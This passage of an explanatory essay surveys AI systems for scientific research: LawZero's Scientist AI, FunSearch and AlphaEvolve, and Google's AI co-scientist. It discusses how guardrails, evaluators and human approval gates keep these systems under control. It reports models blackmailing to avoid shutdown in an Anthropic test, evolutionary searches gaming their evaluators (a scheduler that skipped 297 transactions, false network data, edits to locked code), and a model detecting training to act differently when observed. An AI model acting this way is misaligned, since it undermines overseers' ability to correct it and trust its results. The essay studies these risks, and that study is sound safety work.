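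How much of the agenda people keep therefore depends on how they use the list of proposals. A laboratory might read twenty proposals and run three because they could help its patients. If it instead ran the top proposal every morning, it would keep little more than the choice of domain and the right to refuse. Fornasiere and colleagues want people to play a substantial part. They write that Scientist AI has no desire for new understanding, but they don't recommend this detachment to human scientists, whose questions are rightly shaped by what matters in human life.

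### How agency could return

Bengio and colleagues concede that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent by using a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to reach some goal and acts on the answers. The program would supply the memory that Scientist AI lacks.

Their guardrail is a copy of Scientist AI that estimates whether an answer would lead to harm. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system might estimate a 55% chance that they would, but withhold that prediction because it also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user would cause harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop public users from asking how an agent would behave, which is the easiest way to get a plan out of a predictor.

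Both safeguards work better against harmful answers than against loops. The research cycle becomes a loop if a robotic laboratory takes over the experiments from people. Each query would be factual ("which of these experiments would be the most informative?") and nearly every answer would be harmless, so the filters would seldom intervene. But the system as a whole would still be an agent that gathered information about its topic for as long as the program ran. Bengio and colleagues accept that narrow agents may be safe enough if their knowledge and actions stay within a specialised field, and they give robotic drug discovery as an example. They also say that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse, and they call for legislation and treaties.

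Another difficulty is that answers influence the people who read them. A forecast that a bank will fail could start the run that ruins it, while a forecast that it will survive could calm its customers. Either forecast might then prove accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give. Similarly, if Scientist AI gives a research hypothesis a 3% chance of being true, funders may drop it, and then nobody collects the evidence that could have corrected the estimate.

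To deal with this, Bengio and colleagues would ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. A second copy would then judge whether releasing the answer might do harm. The drawback is that the answer describes a world slightly different from the one in which people read it. The imagined situation must also be consistent with the data. If it is impossible, probabilities conditional on it are undefined and any answer would count as correct, which could allow hidden influence. The guardrail should therefore reject queries with impossible or extremely improbable premises.

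The 2026 version handles influence more directly. The Predictor estimates what would follow from releasing each possible answer. If there are several answers that would each come true because it was released, a separate program chooses between them by written criteria. The two forecasts about the bank still require such a choice, but people can audit the criteria. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to hypothetical questions about the effects of releasing an answer remains an open problem.

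Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system rewarded for long-run accuracy could score well by making the world more predictable. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match, then plays for Brazil and loses on purpose. The safeguard is the fixed training objective, which the 2026 paper develops into a requirement called consequence invariance. Training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what its answers bring about. Developers may include events that follow an answer in a later Predictor's data as ordinary observations, but they may not choose between versions by their errors after release. A company selling forecasts would find this rule hard to follow, because customers will prefer the version with the best record.

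One of the theories might also contain a hidden goal, if it included instructions as well as an explanation of the data. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely for two reasons. The instructions would make the theory longer and so less probable, and any planning would use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions. They say this threat needs more research.

### Agency that engineers can see

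Putting a predictor in a loop creates what LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* calls explicit agency. Engineers build it on purpose, for example by writing a program that keeps prompting a model to act until a task is done, and anyone who inspects the system can find it. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that nobody designed. LawZero attributes it to how companies train language models, which first learn to imitate human writers, who have goals, and are then rewarded through reinforcement learning for acting coherently to get results.

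As part of its evidence, LawZero cites an experiment in which Anthropic gave several companies' models control of a fictional firm's email account, along with material they could use for blackmail. The models resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown. LawZero acknowledges that the scenario was contrived, and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when its instructions put ethical principles first. The experiment shows that models can act to preserve themselves without a designer intending it, but not how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from the situation. LawZero says that such studies have often not traced the source.

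In 2025 the project emphasised an AI that would not be an agent at all. Its later work tries to keep implicit agency out of the Predictor but allows explicit agency in the code around it. Bengio told Robert Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that his presentations had focused too much on predictors without goals, when the world was demanding and building agents that have them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of Scientist AI as a current research direction.

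A planner with explicit agency can still have reason to seek resources, but in this design the Predictor can estimate the harm of each step before the planner takes it. The guardrail would stop the planner from using a neighbour's idle machine only if its designers had listed that as a harm.

### The safety argument and the evidence so far

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues offers a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even behind its guardrail. The central result is a bound:

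P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

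The bound is useful only if R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but don't measure them. They expect R to be small because these harms would take many false safety judgments that fit together across many queries, and a random network is very unlikely to produce such a pattern. They expect C to be small because training never rewards effects on the world, and so doesn't directly favour the dangerous networks. A critic could reply that training may favour them by accident, if whatever helps a network predict well also tends to produce errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues include accidental links of this kind in C, so the disagreement is about how strong those links are.

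The argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor, and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Honest mistakes are a particular concern in research, where data are scarce. A good Predictor should report high uncertainty there, and a cautious guardrail would then withhold more answers, including some that scientists need. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail may miss it.

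Most of what LawZero has published about Scientist AI is theory. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The paper on the safety argument sets out requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data, but gives no complete algorithm. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions. In July 2026 it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which LawZero said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

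In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, at one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a training technique, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to detect that it is in training. A model that did so might behave differently in training than in use, which would make ordinary training a less reliable way to remove unwanted goals. The experiment didn't test whether a Predictor trained by LawZero's method would be free of such goals, or whether it would propose experiments that scientists found worth running.

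## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: search inside a fixed evaluator

With Scientist AI, people would still run the experiments, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, run thousands or even millions of their own without human approval for each one. Each experiment is a computer program, and a fixed procedure called an evaluator runs it and gives it a numerical score. The system may try anything, but progress is measured only by the score. This evaluator-bounded search has improved on mathematical results that had stood for decades. It also looks safe, because people keep control of both the question and the measure of success.

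### How the loop works

FunSearch came first, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A person supplies the evaluator and a starting program, which can be very simple. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two programs from its database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the weaker one first.
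2. A language model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores its output, or throws it out if it crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid.
4. If the program survives, it goes into the database, and later prompts can draw on it.

The database is divided into separate groups of programs called islands. From time to time, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. This removes weak approaches without letting a single approach take over at once. The language model doesn't change during the search, so any progress the system makes is in the database.

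### Scoring a cap set

The best-known result from FunSearch concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible cap set. A cap set is a collection of points, where each point is a list of coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2. No three distinct points in the set can add up to zero in every coordinate, counting modulo 3 (so 3 and 6 are the same as 0).

In two dimensions there are nine points. Suppose a program proposes (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The four ways to choose three of them give the sums (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). None is zero, so the set passes and scores 4. If the program adds (2,2), then (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which is zero modulo 3, and the evaluator rejects the set. Each of the other four unused points also breaks the rule, so this set can't grow.

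For FunSearch, the researchers wrote a short program that builds a set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that breaks no rule. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. If every point has the same priority and the program takes them in numerical order, it finds the set of four above. In eight dimensions, equal priorities give 256 points out of 6,561. FunSearch found a function that gives 512, more than in any eight-dimensional cap set known at the time.

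Checking such a set is easy. For any two points, only one other point would bring the sum to zero, so the evaluator can check whether that point is in the set for each of the 130,816 pairs in a set of 512. Finding the set by brute force would mean searching about 3^1,600 possibilities.

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions n increases. They take the nth root of a set's size, which gives 2 for the set of four and about 2.18 for the set of 512. The capacity is the highest value that this root can reach or approach, and it is at most 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184 by finding a new way to combine small cap sets into large ones. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates in four symmetrical groups of three, and decided to use that symmetry to raise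 the bound further.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch typically changed 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve, its successor, can change whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Its evaluations can run for hours on specialised chips, and it can optimise several scores at once. The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change and writes the evaluator separately.

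One of AlphaEvolve's targets was matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. The ordinary method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It beat the best known result for 14 matrix sizes in all. The search used approximate numbers, so the evaluator rounded them to whole or half numbers before checking, to make sure the final method was exact.

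Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 non-overlapping spheres so that they all touched a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592.

A larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of which overlapped with the earlier ones. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a construction. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. The system rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in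 several.

Expert advice made a large difference. In one problem about sets of points in a plane with q² points, the evaluator measured the size of each set but gave no indication of how much improvement was possible. AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. When the researchers told it that about q^(3/2) could be left out, which is far more when q is large, it immediately found sets that left out roughly that many and eventually matched the known result.

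By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report, also lists a 30% cut in certain DNA-sequencing errors and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. The system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, a task that had previously taken people months. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to Google product manager Nawalgaria. Researchers outside Google have built open-source versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

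Some of this progress is less inventive than the scores suggest. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems and found that the most common change was adjusting numerical settings. When they took 15 programs from partway through mathematical runs and tuned only the settings with a standard method, 13 matched or beat the best program from the full run. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines of code were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

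Comparisons with simpler methods are also often unfair, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. Improving an old program takes about six times as much text processing as writing a fresh one, because the prompt must include the earlier work. When Oved's team at IBM gave both methods the same budget and removed invalid programs, evolutionary search won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. The team notes that the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped, so the advantage could grow with a larger budget.

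### What the system chooses

AlphaEvolve chooses its experiments in the sense that it writes the next program to test. Some related systems also choose where to spend effort. ShinkaEvolve picks which language model to ask, and EvoX changes its rule for selecting programs during a run. But people choose the area, the question, the budget and the standard of success. In a diagram, Novikov and colleagues write "Human defines 'What?'" and leave the "How?" to AlphaEvolve. This is about level 3 on King's scale, like the robot scientist Adam.

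Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are strongest in intelligence. Their affordances are narrow, since a candidate program can compute and return an answer but has no authorised way to spend money, open an account or start a new project. Their goal-directedness is limited. The loop favours high scores over low ones, which is enough to give it a preference, but that preference is written in the evaluator, where people can read, change or delete it.

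Evolutionary search also has a short horizon, because it mostly keeps programs for their current scores. A program that scores badly now but would make better ones possible later has little chance of surviving, although the islands give unusual programs some protection. The planner described earlier, by contrast, gave up one experiment to obtain a second machine because it foresaw the later benefit.

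More computing power would still help AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with 20 parallel processes beat a published record much sooner than runs with two, though at a higher total cost. Users set the number of processes, and AlphaEvolve has no way to request more in its ordinary loop.

Selection could, however, produce something like resource seeking without any planning. If a candidate happened to run past its 100 seconds and the evaluator didn't detect it, the candidate would probably find a better construction, score higher and be used as an example for later programs. After many rounds, most of the programs might be overrunning. Software that the candidates can't change therefore has to enforce the time limit, even if the system can't plan ahead.

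### When the evaluator is wrong

The score from a fixed evaluator may not capture what people meant. Reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, is common in this kind of search.

Oved and colleagues describe a task in which programs had to schedule 300 transactions as efficiently as possible. One program scheduled only three, but the evaluator accepted it and scored it about five times as high as the best independently written programs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick because the search kept copying the top-scoring program. Once the team required every program to schedule all 300 transactions, that search method's advantage fell from about 400% to 2%.

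Another of their tasks was to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program itself submitted, so a program could get a low cost by submitting false data. Rerunning the evaluator gave the same wrong answer. The team caught the error only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

The same thing happened in a task described by *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI in computer systems research. The goal was to spread work evenly among a language model's "experts", the parts that each handle some of the input. One program achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. Hacks were more frequent and harder to spot when the language model writing the programs could rewrite whole files instead of making small edits.

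Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators in mathematics too, when a condition had to hold for a whole function but the evaluator checked it only at separate points. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a thousand points, a candidate can dip below zero between them and still pass.

A program can also do well on the evaluator's examples and badly on others. Pelleriti and colleagues tested programs from coding contests on private examples not used in the search. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems with available scores. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The gains on test data were smaller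 than the search results had suggested.

These failures produced false results and wasted computing time. None involved a system escaping its operators' control, so the safety claim still holds in that sense. But they weaken any argument that a search must do what people want because people wrote the scoring function. If an engineer had deployed the three-transaction scheduler because it scored well, 297 transactions would not have been processed.

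People can add checks for hacks. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent inspects each successful program and stops suspected hacks from influencing later ones. This helps against tricks visible in the code. But the inspector is a language model, and Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation.

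### Computing power for Google

AlphaEvolve has increased its developer's resources, though only because people asked it to. Novikov and colleagues gave it four engineering problems at Google, each with a safeguard besides the search score.

| Problem that people set | Result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Assign jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Engineers tested the rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used; it only ranks machines already judged suitable |
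| Divide up matrix multiplications used to train the Gemini language models | Calculations 23% faster on average; Gemini's training time down 1% | Half the input sizes stayed out of the search; the system couldn't change the mathematics |
| Speed up code for attention, a central operation in language models | Main calculation 32% faster | Tests on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts |
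| Simplify an arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked |

For a company with a million identical machines, recovering 0.7% of their capacity would be equivalent to adding 7,000 machines. AlphaEvolve itself was not given the extra capacity. Google could use it for web searches, training models or more AlphaEvolve runs, and the scheduling program had no influence over that choice.

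This differs from the resource seeking that worries Omohundro and Bostrom, because saving resources was AlphaEvolve's assigned goal. The distinction matters for control, but the effect on AI development may be similar. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's programs, so training Gemini faster could lead to better models and then to better searches. A 1% saving is small, and people still decide at each stage whether to continue, though they have a strong commercial reason to do so.

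### Letting the system change the evaluator

The evaluator is the research question in a form a computer can run. If the search could edit the cap set evaluator, the easiest way to raise the score would be to delete the rule about sums, which would involve no mathematical discovery. In two dimensions, all nine points would then pass and the score would rise from 4 to 9. In eight dimensions, it would rise to 6,561.

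A more interesting edit would be to forbid four points from adding up to zero instead of three. Somebody would have to judge whether that was a cheat or a worthwhile new problem, because a higher score can't show which. A system allowed to make that change would have moved from searching for answers to setting problems.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria for improvement. Once the criteria can change, there is no fixed standard for judging whether the system is getting better. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed are of the bounded kind.

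The boundary can fail by accident. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. One program scored well by returning a list of the wrong length, because the evaluator didn't check the length. Another changed code that the researchers had marked as locked. The search software, OpenEvolve, didn't enforce the marks, and its standard prompt didn't mention them, so the language model writing the programs may have had no way of knowing the code was locked.

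*Evo-Bench* (2026) uses a firmer separation. An AI system can rewrite the software around a language model and can see the expected answers and scores on validation tasks, because it needs them to diagnose failures. But it can write only to its own workspace, and the scoring code runs elsewhere. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a similar precaution for programs that train language models. The test environment inserts its own data and error measure each time, overriding any changes. The drawback is that the search can't discover a better way of measuring error during training.

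In practice, the evaluator stays fixed only during a run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. AlphaEvolve couldn't change the evaluator, but the mathematicians kept revising their experiments as they saw results, discovered missing conditions and worked out what they wanted to know. An AI assistant often drafted the evaluator from their description, and another AI program looked for known types of reward hacking before the run began.

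Much of the problem-setting therefore happens between runs. An AI that took over revising the evaluator could gradually change the question even if the evaluator were locked during each search. The mathematicians could prevent this by reading each new version and rejecting unwanted changes, if they understood the code well enough to notice them. Google Cloud makes its customers responsible for designing and implementing the evaluator, and they may have little experience of how such searches go wrong.

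### How far cheap checks reach

A proof checker is the most reliable evaluator available. Lean, for example, is a programming language for mathematics that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Chen and colleagues rank formal checkers of this kind highest among evaluators and a model's assessment of its own work lowest.

Georgiev and colleagues combined a proof checker with AlphaEvolve on the Kakeya problem, the problem of finding the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, an AI system called Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and another called AlphaProof turned the argument into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the proof involved more advanced mathematics that AlphaProof couldn't handle, so the researchers checked it by hand.

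Even a perfect proof checker is a limited guide for search. It may reject two failed proofs without indicating that one was nearly right, whereas the cap set evaluator scores a set of 500 points above one of 400. It also checks only the statement it receives, so if somebody leaves out a condition when translating a problem into Lean, it may accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

The cap set evaluator has a different gap. A set of 512 points that passes proves that a cap set of that size exists, but failed attempts to find one with 513 points, however many, don't prove that none exists. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best suited to constructions that experts could have reached with known ideas and enough time, and poorly suited to problems that need deep new insights. This limit applies to the method rather than to AI in mathematics generally. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning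 Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) mentions Aletheia, a later DeepMind system that has produced several papers with little human help.

Outside mathematics and computing, the main obstacle is usually the time and money each test takes. Novikov and colleagues excluded problems that need manual experiments. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If each evaluation took a week, a search that needed 1,000 of them in sequence would take about 19 years.

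A simulator could make the tests cheaper. Google used one to develop its scheduling rule, and later measurements in its data centres agreed with the simulated results. A human cell is much harder to simulate accurately, and a search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to find some that score well only because the simulation is wrong. The best candidates would still need laboratory tests, and someone would have to choose which few to test.

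Chen and colleagues separate checking an answer from the earlier problem of choosing what is worth checking, and their ranking of evaluators covers only the checking. A program that counts the points in a cap set can't measure how much the cap set matters compared with a cancer drug.

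## Google's AI co-scientist: the AI proposes and people choose

AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator that can score thousands of answers, and most questions in biology don't have one. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) announced in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, handles such questions by ranking hypotheses through debates between language models. The system runs no laboratory experiments. People state the goal, read the highest-ranked hypotheses and decide which to test.

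### From a goal to a ranked list

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, in anything from one sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and can add constraints such as the techniques the laboratory can use. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system then divides the work between agents that all use Google's Gemini model but have different instructions:

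- a generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists
- a reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty
- a ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each one a rating
- an evolution agent improves the top-ranked hypotheses, for example by combining them
- a proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates
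- a meta-review agent looks for patterns across the whole run

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A hypothesis gains points by winning a comparison, and gains more if its opponent is highly rated. In the standard version, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. Within a run, a supervisor agent divides computing power among the other agents and decides when to stop, while people choose the area, the question and the laboratory tests. This division of work puts the system at about level 2 on King's scale of research autonomy.

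An Elo rating reflects which hypotheses a language model judged better, and these may not be the truest or most useful ones. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computing power, but no independent measure confirmed that the hypotheses were improving. Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but its lead was small, since the average of ranks 1 to 4 is 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say that larger studies are needed for reliable conclusions.

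### What the laboratories tested

The laboratory results are stronger evidence. Three of the tests below concern acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer.

| Question that people set | Who chose what to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which approved drugs might treat AML? | Oncologists picked 5 of the 30 top-ranked drugs | 3 of the 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Which drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML might treat it? | Experts reviewed the ranked list and picked 3 | 1 of the 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
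| Which combinations of drugs might work better together against AML? | The team tested 7 combinations that the system proposed | 5 worked better together in one type of leukaemia cell, 3 in another, and 2 in both |
| Which changes in gene regulation could a drug target to treat liver scarring? | Experts picked 3 top-ranked targets | Drugs against 2 of the 3 reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells |
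| How do certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria? | Nobody, because the researchers already had an unpublished answer | The top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer |

In the second test, the drug KIRA6 halved the viability of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, but it took 180 nanomolar to do the same to non-leukaemia cells. That 18-fold gap could leave room for a dose that kills the cancer and spares healthy tissue. The gap was much smaller for a second leukaemia line, which required 144 nanomolar. The remaining two lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was less effective against them than against the non-leukaemia cells.

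Some of the successful drugs in the first test, which had a hit rate of three in five, were also less novel than they might seem. Binimetinib, for example, had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial with AML patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed it for patients who had not yet been treated. Gottweis and colleagues stress that results in cell lines are a first check and don't guarantee that a drug will work in people.

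The oncologists chose the five drugs for their likely effects on the disease, so the hit rate reflects both the AI's proposals and the oncologists' selection. The test doesn't show how many of the other 25 drugs would have worked, or whether the AI's top-ranked drug was any better than its thirtieth. In the bacterial test, people didn't select among the AI's answers, but the researchers did choose a problem that they knew had an answer. Choosing such a problem is often a large part of the work.

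*Nature* published the study in May 2026. According to Nature Asia, both the Co-Scientist team and the developers of Robin, another AI system for science, emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. But Gottweis and colleagues expect that connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories could eventually create an autonomous cycle of hypotheses and experiments. Whether people still choose which hypotheses to test would then depend on someone deciding to keep that step.

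### How much choice the gate leaves

Suppose a system generates 1,000 hypotheses and shows the best five to a person, who picks one. If each halving of the candidates counts as one bit of selection, going from 1,000 to one takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. The system cuts the list to five, which supplies log₂(200), or 7.6 bits. The person supplies log₂(5), or 2.3 bits, less than a quarter of the total.

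The same calculation works for the first leukaemia test if it starts from the full list of 2,300 approved drugs that the researchers gave Co-Scientist.

| Case | Candidates | Shown to people | Chosen | AI's selection | People's selection | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 7.6 bits | 2.3 bits | 23% |
| Leukaemia drugs | 2,300 | 30 | 5 | 6.3 bits | 2.6 bits | 29% |
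| Small run in which a person reads everything | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 bits | 4.3 bits | 100% |

The drug search covered 34 types of cancer, and the researchers chose AML for the laboratory tests before the oncologists saw any drugs. Choosing one cancer from 34 adds 5.1 bits, which raises the human share from 29% to 55%. By this measure, setting the problem gave people about twice as much influence as approving the drugs.

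Counting bits treats all candidates as equally important and leaves out the power to refuse. A person who dislikes all five hypotheses can reject them and ask for more. If testing one of them would be dangerous, a person who recognises this can stop the experiment, however small their share of the selection. Requiring human approval can therefore protect well against recognisable hazards and still give people little control over the direction of research.

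The system could also influence that direction without proposing anything that looks wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses would require more computing power for the AI, and the ranking favoured them, they could fill all five places on the shortlist. The person would then have to approve more computing power or refuse the whole list. If the need for computing power were unrelated to quality, an unbiased ranking would include an average of only one such hypothesis in every two shortlists. There is no evidence that Co-Scientist has this bias, but the person couldn't detect it from the five hypotheses alone.

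Showing the person a random sample of 20 of the 995 rejected candidates would help. About 18 of them would need no extra computing power, and the contrast with the shortlist would be obvious. Sampling is much worse at finding a single good idea that the system rejected, because a sample of 20 would include it only 2% of the time.

A second model could read all 1,000 candidates and criticise the shortlist or draw up its own. Co-Scientist already has an internal critic, but in the published study every agent used Gemini 2.0, so the critic may share the generator's blind spots. A model from another company might have different ones. When Gottweis and colleagues asked two OpenAI models and two Gemini models to judge the final outputs, all four preferred Co-Scientist's. They may have agreed because the outputs were good, or because language models tend to favour the same kinds of output.

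The most direct remedy is to limit the number of proposals so that a person can read them all. At ten minutes each, 20 proposals take a little over three hours, while 1,000 take more than four working weeks. The limit could exclude good ideas, though, since Co-Scientist's ratings showed no sign of levelling off as it did more work. Human review also adds delay, which matters more when the experiments are fast.

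### Does the approver judge well?

Research taste is the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth the effort. A person with poor taste could read every proposal and still choose badly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure one part of this skill with *TASTE*, which tests how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

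For each of 45 research questions, an AI model wrote 80 candidate proposals, and an automated process with some human feedback cut them to three. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set of three independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

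Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Before discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If one of the two proposals being compared really was better, and the researchers made independent errors at the same rate, 53% agreement would mean that each picked the better one about 62% of the time.

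Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which were less than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points between the scores, included pairs of proposals from different questions, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs at 77%.

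The 77% figure therefore applies to relatively clear cases. Shortlisted proposals are usually harder to choose between, because the system has already removed the ones it rated as weak. If an approver picks almost at random from the last five, they still supply 2.3 bits of selection, but little judgment.

Recordings of the discussions suggest that some disagreements are easy to fix. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would help with both. But 23% of cases came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. When a laboratory relies on one approver, that person decides such questions. In TASTE, one researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs.

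The best-scoring AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tries, so this result is only narrowly better than chance. The comparison also favours people, who could discuss the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

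The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A model screening proposals for an approval gate would usually be comparing proposals for the same question, so it might favour those that follow the scientist's wording closely over ones that would teach the scientist more.

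AI models do much better at choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. To reach the same score, the best expert attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

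*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found a similar split. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. That shortfall is harder to interpret, because a proposal that nobody pursued may still have been good.

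These results give some support to keeping people in charge of setting problems, for quality as well as safety. They give less support to having people approve every experiment on a question they have already chosen, because the best models may now choose experiments better than people do.

### Consulting a stored model of one researcher

A researcher can't answer every question that an AI raises over months of work, but a program could store the researcher's preferences and answer in their place. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. Their system studied how a simulated four-legged robot could learn to walk through a field of obstacles. An earlier version of the system kept making small improvements to its best design instead of testing new ideas.

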